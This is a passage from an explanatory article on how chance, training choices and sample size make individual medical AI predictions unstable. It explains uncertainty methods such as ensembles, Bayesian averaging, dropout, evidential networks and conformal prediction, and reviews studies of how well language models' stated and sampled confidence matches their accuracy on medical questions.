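Logistic regression and the neural network agree about patient 195, but logistic regression flagged about 74% of all patients and the neural network about 36%. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe both models as well calibrated and attribute the difference to patients near the threshold. The published figures suggest instead that the difference arose because the neural network understated low risks. About 5% of the patients to whom it gave a risk below 2% had a clot. An error of a few percentage points is easy to miss on a calibration plot that runs from 0% to 100%, but it can change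 which patients are flagged when the threshold is 2%.

Most of the disagreement over patient 195 is therefore a calibration problem, which developers can check for and often correct. The models were also tested on the same patients used to train them, so the results could be worse on new patients.

### 1,500 networks with different starting weights

Measuring the effect of chance alone requires networks that are identical in every other way. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) used five sets of medical images (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four network designs. They trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations, and another 500 to study the effect of size. Each network began with weights learned from ordinary photographs, except for a new last layer with random weights,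 and was then trained in full on the medical images. Within each group of 50, only the starting weights of the last layer differed.

The team checked whether the 95% confidence interval for each network's accuracy overlapped with that of the best network in its group. Only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment were distinguishable from the best. Networks that did well on the validation images, which developers normally use to choose a model, often did less well on the test images.

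This test is lenient, especially with little data. There were only 156 breast ultrasound test images, so a network with 79% accuracy counted as equal to one with 90%. A stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished many more of them. Under this test, only 12% of the other networks using the ConvNeXt design for abdominal CT were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. However, choosing the best of 50 networks after seeing the results exaggerates its lead. Even under the stricter test, every group included other networks that were indistinguishable from the best.

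Lockfisch and colleagues called a prediction unstable if the 50 networks did not all agree. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with ConvNeXt, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with a design called EfficientNetB2. One differing network is enough to make a case unstable, so this share can be high even when most pairs of networks agree. Two networks picked at random from the breast ultrasound group agreed on 89% of the images, and two from the blood-cell group agreed on 99.6%. For a hospital that uses one network, the 11% disagreement on breast images is probably more useful than the 50%, because it is the chance that another network from the same group would have given a different answer.

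The team also scored how strongly the networks agreed on each image. Suppose that 40 of 50 networks call a breast lump benign and 10 call it malignant. The chance that two different networks agree is

(40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 67%.

With two possible answers and 50 networks, this chance can't fall below 49%, so the team rescaled it so that 49% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. On this scale, this lump scores 0.36.

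These comparisons were all between networks of the same design, so they don't show how often, for example, a ResNet and a ConvNeXt of similar accuracy would disagree about a patient.

### Does a larger network help?

A larger network can represent more complicated patterns, so its predictions might vary more from one training run to the next. To test this, Lockfisch and colleagues compared versions of EfficientNet with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights, again training 50 networks of each size per dataset. In the table, a case is stable if all 50 networks agree on it.

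| Images | Accuracy, smaller | Accuracy, larger | Change in share of stable cases (points) | Cases that became stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 | 5.4% |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 | 30.8% |

Predictions became much more stable on the two datasets where accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but stability hardly changed on the others. Size seems to affect stability mainly through its effect on accuracy. But the last column shows that stability can change for individual patients even when the totals are similar. On chest X-rays, the overall share of stable cases barely changed, yet about one case in 20 switched from stable to unstable or the reverse.

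More accurate networks should also agree more often, for a mathematical reason. Suppose that when a share q of the networks call a lump malignant, a share q of such lumps really are malignant. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. The breast ultrasound results fit this well, with the EfficientNetB2 networks wrong on 11.5% of the images and pairs of them disagreeing on 10.6%.

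### Errors that all the networks share

The chest X-ray results don't fit the formula. Each network was wrong on about 17% of findings, but two networks of the same design disagreed on only about 3%. Each finding is either present or absent, so when two networks disagree, exactly one is wrong. Each network is therefore wrong alone on about 1.5% of findings, and both are wrong on about 15.5%, so they share roughly nine in ten of their errors.

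Deferring cases on which networks disagree does not catch errors that all of them make. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten networks into an ensemble that answered only when all its members agreed and otherwise deferred the case to a clinician. The ensembles answered fewer cases, but their answers were usually more accurate and more consistent. On abdominal CT with ResNet50, for example, two single networks agreed on 95.9% of cases, while two ensembles of ten agreed on 97.5% of the cases they answered. Agreement fell for two of the four designs on breast ultrasound, perhaps because cases that one ensemble answered and the other deferred did not count as agreement. On chest X-rays, many wrong answers were unanimous, so the ensembles did not defer those cases.

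The team suspects biases that all the networks learned, and the labels may be one source of them. This X-ray collection labels some findings "uncertain", and the team had to count these as present for some types of finding and absent for others. All 50 networks would learn the same convention, whether or not it was right.

Developers can also try to make models agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose correcting training labels that no good model can predict, using validation cases to correct models that are biased for a particular kind of case, and adjusting pairs of models that disagree. They then combine the results into one simpler model. Correcting labels requires care in medicine, because a label that no model can predict might be a mistake or might be correct for a patient with an unusual disease.

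### The order of the data and the training settings

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a chest X-ray network 50 times with the same images, settings and starting weights, changing only the order of the training images. Across the 50 runs, one X-ray's predicted risk of pneumonia ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile of the test set. Across all images and 14 findings, the gap between an image's highest and lowest rank averaged 43 percentile points.

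AUROC hardly changed between runs. For pneumonia it averaged 0.76, and 95% of the runs fell within a range of 0.023. AUROC is an average over many pairs of patients, so a patient who moves up the ranking in one run is offset by another who moves down. *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern for networks that use health records. Neither AUROC nor calibration error reflected how much the predictions for individual patients varied.

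The large changes in rank would probably affect care less than their size suggests. The average predicted risk of pneumonia was only 1.2%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.4 percentage points, so many of these changes would not move a patient across any treatment threshold. Averaging ten networks also cut the standard deviation from 54% to 17% of the average prediction, almost exactly the factor of √10 expected from averaging ten independent random errors. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were inconsistent too, disagreeing with a colleague on 30% of abdominal CT scans and with their own earlier reading on 25%.

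Chance affects some networks' performance more than others'. *Cracks in Embeddings* reports a small recent test in which four chest X-ray models were each retrained with three new random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a training run). The standard deviation of the average AUROC was at most 0.001 for two of the models and 0.014 for the least stable one, whose average was also well below its result with the original seed. A single run of that model would have given a misleading figure. According to *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, most studies in that field neither say whether they fixed the seed nor report how much performance varied between runs.

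The settings developers choose can affect predictions as much as chance does. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, trained random forests on 752 heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days. With the software's default settings, which let the trees grow to any depth, a patient's predicted risk changed by an average of 4.7 percentage points when they retrained the model on resampled data. Limiting the trees to three levels cut this to 1.9 points. But when they set aside 300 of the patients to correct the model's calibration, the average change rose to 4.5 points, mainly because this left fewer patients for training.

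### The particular sample of patients

Riley and Collins used bootstrapping, the resampling method that Kompa and colleagues applied to their heart patients. Riley and Collins recommend repeating it at least 200 times, rebuilding the model from scratch each time, including any automatic choice of settings.

Predictions depend heavily on the sample when the dataset is small. In a simulation, Riley and Collins trained 1,000 regression models, each on a different sample of 100 people. One person with a true risk of about 50% received predictions from 14% to 85%. Under a standard formula, the recommended minimum for this model is 385 people. At that size, the average predictions were fairly stable, but individual predictions still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the predictions for someone with a true risk of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points.

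The same thing happens with real data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used records of 40,830 heart-attack patients. For a patient with a predicted 20% risk of death, models trained on different resamples of these records gave risks between 15% and 25%. With only 500 of the patients, the range was about 0% to 80%. Yet the AUROC, the usual measure of performance, stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the models trained on 500 patients, so it gave little indication of how much their predictions for a single patient varied.

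Training on more patients would solve the problem of uncertain predictions if sampling were its only cause. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* by training 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining or completing the data and three hospitals, and trained a model for each of the 594 combinations on each of 100 random samples. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients.

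When only the sample changed, the range containing 95% of a patient's predictions was on average 22 percentage points wide with 400 training patients and 4 points wide with 10,000. When everything changed, it averaged 39 points even with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 99 points. When surgery was recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models gave a patient a different recommendation from the majority. The average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout.

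These were regression and tree-based models, not deep networks, and the team generated the large training sets artificially from data on about 1,000 real patients. The 39 points also include differences between hospitals and measurements, so they don't measure the effect of design choices alone. A confidence interval that reflects only the sampling of patients would still miss most of this variation.

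Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that such models are useless. A model can improve outcomes for patients as a group even if another equally good model would lead to different decisions for some of them. That benefit is a reasonable argument for using a model, but it doesn't justify telling a patient that their own risk is exactly 12%.

### Training randomness and sampling variation

Ordinary logistic regression gives the same weights every time it is fitted to the same data, so all its instability under resampling comes from the sample. A deep network also varies between training runs on the same data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the effects of the sample and the training run by training networks repeatedly on resampled versions of a training set, usually 25 networks on each of 25 versions.

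A small invented example shows how the separation works. Suppose that two networks trained on one version of the data give a patient risks of 30% and 50%, and two trained on another version give 40% and 60%. The averages for the two versions are 40% and 50%, which differ because of the sample. Within each version, the networks differ because of training randomness. In terms of variance (in squared percentage points),

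total (125) = sampling (25) + training randomness (100),

so sampling variation is 0.25 times as large as training randomness. Jain and Bates used a measure based on entropy instead of variance, but the logic is the same.

Training randomness caused more variation than sampling did in all four tests. Sampling variation was 11% as large as variation from training randomness for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs), 30% for a set of more than a million photographs, 37% for news articles, and 66% for the only medical dataset (900 images of skin lesions).

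An ordinary ensemble trains its networks on the same data with different seeds, so their disagreement reflects training randomness but not sampling variation. It would miss only about a tenth of the total variation for the CIFAR-10 photographs but roughly 40% for the skin lesions, so its networks could agree closely on a lesion prediction that training on a different set of 900 images would have changed.

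Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. The skin-lesion result makes this doubtful for small medical datasets, because averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty from data sampling. Dataset size may not fully explain that result, since cutting CIFAR-10 to 5% of its size raised the ratio only from 0.11 to 0.21. In the skin-lesion test, they trained only a small network on features from a fixed, previously trained one, which may have reduced training randomness. The ratio also depends on the resampling method. For the full CIFAR-10, it was 0.24 when they left some images out completely, as in ordinary bootstrapping, instead of giving every image a random weight.

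### Differences that ordinary tests miss

These experiments mostly tested networks on cases from the same source as their training data. D'Amour and colleagues also ran stress tests, which check how a model behaves under specific conditions that matter in use. If networks that are equally accurate on the ordinary test perform differently on a stress test, accuracy on the ordinary test is not enough to predict how a model will behave in those conditions.

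Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their AUROC varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

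A similar test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between ten networks within some skin types than overall, but the variation was larger than chance would easily explain in only one of the four types tested, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). The researchers call the result exploratory.

Their third medical experiment used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 networks, using three designs with five random seeds each, and all had similar accuracy on the unaltered test data. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra tests for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing and choice of tests partly reflect how the hospital works. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, accuracy fell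 and the differences between the networks grew. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

Averaging the networks might not fix this, because some may rely heavily on the hospital's routine. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements that rule out unwanted solutions. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day was as accurate on the ordinary test as networks trained with it.

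## How is uncertainty computed in a deep network?

Training 50 or 500 networks shows how much a prediction depends on chance, but few hospitals could do that for every model they use. The usual methods estimate uncertainty from one network or a handful. Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities of a single network. Bayesian averaging, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles produce several predictions for the same patient and compare them. An evidential network outputs an uncertainty score along with its prediction, and conformal prediction turns any model's scores into a set of possible answers. Language models need other methods because they answer in words.

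### Temperature scaling

With temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues' correction for overconfidence, the softmax formula becomes

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T is the number that divides every logit, z_k is the logit for diagnosis k and the sum runs over all the diagnoses. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out cases. Suppose that a network gives three diagnoses the logits 3, 1 and 0. With T = 1, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2 they are 63%, 23% and 14%.

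The network still outputs one probability per diagnosis, and these probabilities depend only on the logits. If an ordinary chest X-ray and one of a patient with mirrored organs produce the same logits, they get the same probabilities whatever the value of T. Temperature scaling can make the probabilities right on average for patients like those in the held-out set. The probabilities can then reflect the aleatoric uncertainty typical of such patients, but not epistemic uncertainty about an unusual patient. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a corrected network can still be confidently wrong when the data change.

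### Bayesian averaging over weights

Ordinary training keeps one of the many combinations of weights that fit the data, whereas a Bayesian neural network gives every combination a probability. It starts with a prior, p(w), which describes how plausible the weights w are before training, and Bayes' rule updates the prior using the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w).

The predicted probability of outcome y for a patient with inputs x is then an average over all possible weights:

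p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Suppose that only three combinations of weights were possible, all equally plausible before training. If the probabilities of the training data under the three are in the ratio 5:3:2, their own probabilities after training are 50%, 30% and 20%. If they give a patient risks of 10%, 20% and 60%, the averaged risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 23%.

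The output is this average and the spread of the individual risks around it. Each individual risk expresses aleatoric uncertainty, while the differences between them express epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as more data rule out more combinations of weights. The method can't detect an error that every combination shares, such as one caused by a biased instrument.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it in several ways:

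- Variational inference usually assumes that each weight follows a bell curve and learns the centre and width of each curve, which doubles the number of values to learn.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the possible weights at random and visits the more probable ones more often. It is more faithful to the formula but very slow.
- The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. A weight that can change a lot without harming the fit is uncertain. Developers often apply this to the last layer only, which ignores uncertainty in how the earlier layers process the image.

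Gillis and Trappenberg report that Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse than ensembles in tests. They explain this with a 2020 finding by Fort and colleagues that good solutions lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights. The common variational approximations explore only one region, so they capture small variations around one good network but miss quite different networks that fit the data equally well.

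### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network S times for the same patient and averaging the results:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/S) × Σ_s p(y | x, w_s),

where w_s stands for the weights still active on run s. They showed that this approximates Bayesian averaging. If five runs give risks of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, the average is 70% and the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points.

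Any network trained with dropout can use Monte Carlo dropout without retraining, which explains much of the method's popularity. Lechuga López and colleagues found it used in work on cancer tissue under the microscope, for example. As in Bayesian averaging, each run's probability reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between runs is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. But switching off a larger share of units generally widens the spread even when the training data are the same, and developers usually choose that share for other reasons. The thinned networks also share most of their weights, so their predictions tend to be too similar, particularly for patients unlike those in the training data.

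### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of M separately trained networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights. Its prediction is the plain average,

p(y | x) = (1/M) × Σ_m p(y | x, w_m),

where w_m are the weights of network m. In the version that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, a network that predicts a number, such as blood pressure, outputs both a prediction f and a noise level s. The variance of the combined prediction then has two parts:

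total variance = average of the s² values + variance of the f values.

Suppose that two networks predict a patient's blood pressure as 134 and 146 mmHg, each with a noise standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The aleatoric variance is 8² = 64, which is the scatter that both networks predict in readings for such patients. The epistemic variance comes from the difference between the two predictions. Each lies 6 mmHg from their mean of 140, so this variance is 6² = 36. The total variance is 100, which gives an overall standard deviation of 10 mmHg.

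Ensembles have outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks of accuracy, calibration and recognising out-of-distribution cases, and Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard. Their lead narrows when developers calibrate the individual networks first. The advantage seems to come from training the networks separately, which leads them to different regions of weight space. In BatchEnsemble, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, the networks share nearly all their weights and are so alike that they behave almost like a single network.

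As the skin-lesion and chest X-ray experiments showed, an ordinary ensemble still misses sampling variation and any errors that all its networks share.

### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

For a diagnosis, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the probability p is 0% or 100%, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. If several networks give a patient the probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, with an average of p̄, then

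H(p̄) = average of the H(p_m) values + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. The same formula works for the runs of Monte Carlo dropout and for samples from a Bayesian network. The table shows the formula applied to pairs of networks.

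| Risks from the two networks | Average risk | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95% and 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1% and 5% | 3% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The first two patients have the same average risk and the same total uncertainty, but they need different responses. When both networks give 50%, both predict that about half the patients with these measurements have the disease. More training data of the same kind probably wouldn't change that, so the doctor should get a different measurement, such as a biopsy or another type of scan. When the networks give 95% and 5%, the 50% average doesn't represent what either network learned, so the doctor shouldn't treat it as even odds. The case should go to a clinician who can judge it without relying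 on the model, and the developers should collect more cases like it.

Both networks can make the same mistake, so zero disagreement, as for the third patient, doesn't mean they are right. Entropy can also understate a disagreement that matters for treatment. Yusufujiang and colleagues flagged patients for a possible blood clot at a risk of 2%, and at that threshold the two networks would lead to opposite decisions for the fourth patient. Their disagreement is only 0.01 bits, so a rule that deferred cases with high disagreement would miss this patient. Where a treatment threshold exists, it is safer to check whether the predictions fall on both sides of it. Some researchers also object to the decomposition itself and doubt that its two terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic.

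### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to make the same distinction in a single run. In the version that Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K diagnoses. The probabilities and the uncertainty u are then

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ_k (e_k + 1).

These numbers describe a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Suppose there are two diagnoses. If the network outputs no evidence for either, S is 2, both probabilities are 50% and u is 1. If it outputs 49 units of evidence for each, S is 100 and both probabilities are still 50%, but u is only 0.02. The first result points to epistemic uncertainty because there is no evidence for either diagnosis, while the second points to aleatoric uncertainty because there is plenty of evidence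 but it conflicts.

However, a unit of evidence does not correspond to a patient or anything else countable. The training data contain the right diagnosis for each case but not the right amount of evidence, so the scale depends heavily on a penalty that the developers add to the loss function. The basic version can also assign a lot of evidence to a patient very different from any in the training data. Prior networks, a related design also from 2018, reduce this problem by training on out-of-distribution cases, but they then depend on how well those cases match the unusual ones seen in the clinic. Posterior networks estimate how densely the training data cover the region around the new patient.

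Evidential networks are common in medical research despite these doubts, probably because they need only one run. Lechuga López and colleagues list uses in prostate cancer grading, eye disease and surgery.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any trained model. It needs a group of calibration patients whose diagnoses the developers know but did not use for training. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, has three steps. With 99 calibration patients and a target coverage of 90%, they are:

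1. For each calibration patient, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off, q. The general rule for the position is (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up, where n is the number of calibration patients. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

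Suppose the 90th score is 0.85, so a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 15% to be included in the set. If the model gives a patient 88% for pneumonia, 9% for heart failure and 3% for a clot in the lung, the set contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, it contains all three diagnoses.

The guarantee depends on where the new patient's score, computed with the true diagnosis, would rank among the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the calibration patients, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined sorted list. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the score takes one of the first 90 positions, which happens 90% of the time (or slightly more if some scores are tied). The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

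The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that the data from the 100 patients would be equally probable in any order. This holds if all of them are randomly sampled from the same population. It fails if the new patient comes from a hospital with different scanners, or if the mix of diseases has changed since calibration.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have the common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. If coverage is 95% for the common form and 45% for the rare one, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 + 45 = 900 patients. The guarantee holds, but it is of little use to someone with the rare form. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration groups. With 99 calibration patients, a hospital's long-run coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Sets with a single diagnosis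 may also be right less than 90% of the time, because the errors may be concentrated in those sets.

The size of a conformal prediction set reflects uncertainty but doesn't show where it comes from. A set may contain three diagnoses because the scan is ambiguous or because the network saw few such patients in training. A hospital that applies conformal prediction to an ensemble can also look at how much the networks disagree. For numerical predictions, a related procedure called conformalized quantile regression shifts a network's lower and upper bounds by the amount found necessary in the calibration patients.

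### The probability of a sentence

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, should favour calibration. This calibration applies to text, however, and Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that the probability of a string of words is not the probability of the diagnosis it describes. For example, a model might give 45% to the answer "myocardial infarction" and 40% to "heart attack", which makes the probability of the diagnosis 85%.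 The probability of an answer also falls as tokens are added. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 60%. Tang and Chen also cite evidence that the later stages of training, which make models follow instructions and suit human preferences, inflate their confidence.

Multiple-choice questions avoid part of the problem because the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. It compared the probability of the answer letter with the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated in its reply. For GPT-4o, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.87 with the letter's probability and 0.70 with the stated confidence. For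 Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, it was 0.71 and 0.51. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Token probabilities separated GPT-4o's answers into a group that was 98% correct and another that was 66% correct. Bentegeac's team chose the cut-off on the same questions, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The team ran the tests in 2024, and users often can't get token probabilities from newer models. Anthropic and Google didn't provide them when the team chose its models, and OpenAI didn't provide them for GPT-5 at the time of a later study.

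Another option is to train the model to give a probability for each item on a list instead of writing a reply. Tang and Chen did this with a medical image model and compared it with a version that wrote its answers. The part of the error due to miscalibration fell by a factor of 9 to 126 on three of four kinds of task, while the predictions stayed about as good. The version that wrote text remained better at counting cells. The version that gave probabilities also learned from more labels per image and had an extra trained component, so the change in output may not explain all of the gain.

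### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in these studies, in September 2026 and asked it for a probability for every option. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for both studies, leaving out two smaller versions of GPT-5.

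| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam questions | 88.6% | 0.060 | Boie and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Exam questions | 91.1% | 0.063 | Boie and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Exam questions | 90.4% | 0.094 | Boie and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Exam questions | 85.7% | 0.127 | Boie and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | Exam questions, some unanswerable | 82.7% | 0.146 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
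| GPT-6 Sol | Research abstracts | 78.2% | 0.141 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| GPT-6 Sol | Difficult case reports | 82.4% | 0.084 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |

GPT-6 Sol was tested on different questions, so the table doesn't show that calibration has got worse. Its exam set, MetaMedQA, includes 277 questions with no correct medical answer, 100 of them about an organ that doesn't exist. The model answered 94.6% of the other 1,096 questions correctly, and about three quarters of its errors came from the 277. Its average stated probability was 97%, so most of the overconfidence on this set probably came from questions it should have rejected.

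GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities were also mostly very high. It gave a probability of at least 90% for 93% of its MetaMedQA answers, and 86% of those answers were correct. Only 41% of the answers it rated between 80% and 90% were correct, so a doctor who took 85% to mean "probably right" would have been misled more often than not.

Even so, the probabilities were useful for ranking answers. Jev, the study's main subject, gives probabilities for fixed options and doesn't write text. Its ECE on MetaMedQA was much lower, at 0.063. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, GPT-6 Sol was about as accurate as Jev (94% for both). A hospital that sets its own cut-off on local cases needs good ranking more than calibrated probabilities.

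Boie and colleagues also found that calibration varied between specialties, with an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of this variation is chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would typically show a gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on 100 questions. Differences in the difficulty and wording of the questions may explain some of the rest. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but clearly worse calibrated. This fits a result from outside medicine, where *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

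Results on images are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) covers 318 cases. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated its confidence five out of five, its diagnosis agreed with the dermatologists' 67% of the time. The figure was 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The models' confidence correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence about the same case (0.05 to 0.18). *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, another small test, found no significant relation between ChatGPT-5's confidence and its accuracy.

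A high ECE can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports ECEs of 0.251 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.083 for Gemini 3 Pro on blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), were almost equal at 0.104 and 0.109. A model whose probabilities are off by 25 points on average can hardly have such a low Brier score unless most of its answers are right, so Claude's stated probabilities were probably too low.

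### Agreement across repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 ultrasound cases with five options each. They ran every case 20 times and computed

agreement = 1 − H / log₂ 5,

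where H is the entropy of the 20 answers. If a model picks A twelve times and B eight times, H is 0.97 bits and the agreement is 0.58. If it picks the same option every time, the agreement is 1.

Agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the first stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro (AUROC 0.78 against 0.53) and slightly better for GPT-5 (0.76 against 0.72). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence was slightly better (0.71 against 0.67). Han and colleagues recommend a score that combines the two, which had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but with only 94 cases the confidence intervals overlap widely. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* also reports better calibration from repeated sampling than from stated confidence, in small models that answer questions about images. No prompt wording consistently helped.

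When the answers are free text, software has to group them by meaning before counting. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes the entropy of the groups. Suppose four of ten answers are "heart attack", three are "myocardial infarction" and three are "aortic dissection". Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping by meaning gives one group of seven and one of three, with an entropy of 0.88 bits.

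Repeated answers from one model all come from the same weights, so they are not an ensemble. With only one network, the disagreement between networks in the entropy decomposition is zero by definition, and all the variation counts as aleatoric. That label would be wrong if the answers vary because the model learned too little about the disease. The answers may also not vary at all if the model learned something false.

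Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model's sampled answers all agree but are wrong. They sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On licensing-exam questions, all eight answers agreed from the start in 746 cases, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

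Their remedy is to examine the reasons behind the answers. One check measures whether the eight explanations support one another. Another finds documents with arguments against the answer and asks the model again. Wrong answers changed more often (14% to 27% of the time, depending on the test) than right ones (3% to 6%), but most wrong answers did not change. Using both checks, and a cut-off chosen by a statistical procedure related to conformal prediction, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, a modest improvement on 13.4% given that nearly half of the questions went unanswered. The model is also far weaker than the leading ones, which may be wrong less often when their answers are unanimous.

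### Questions that should go unanswered

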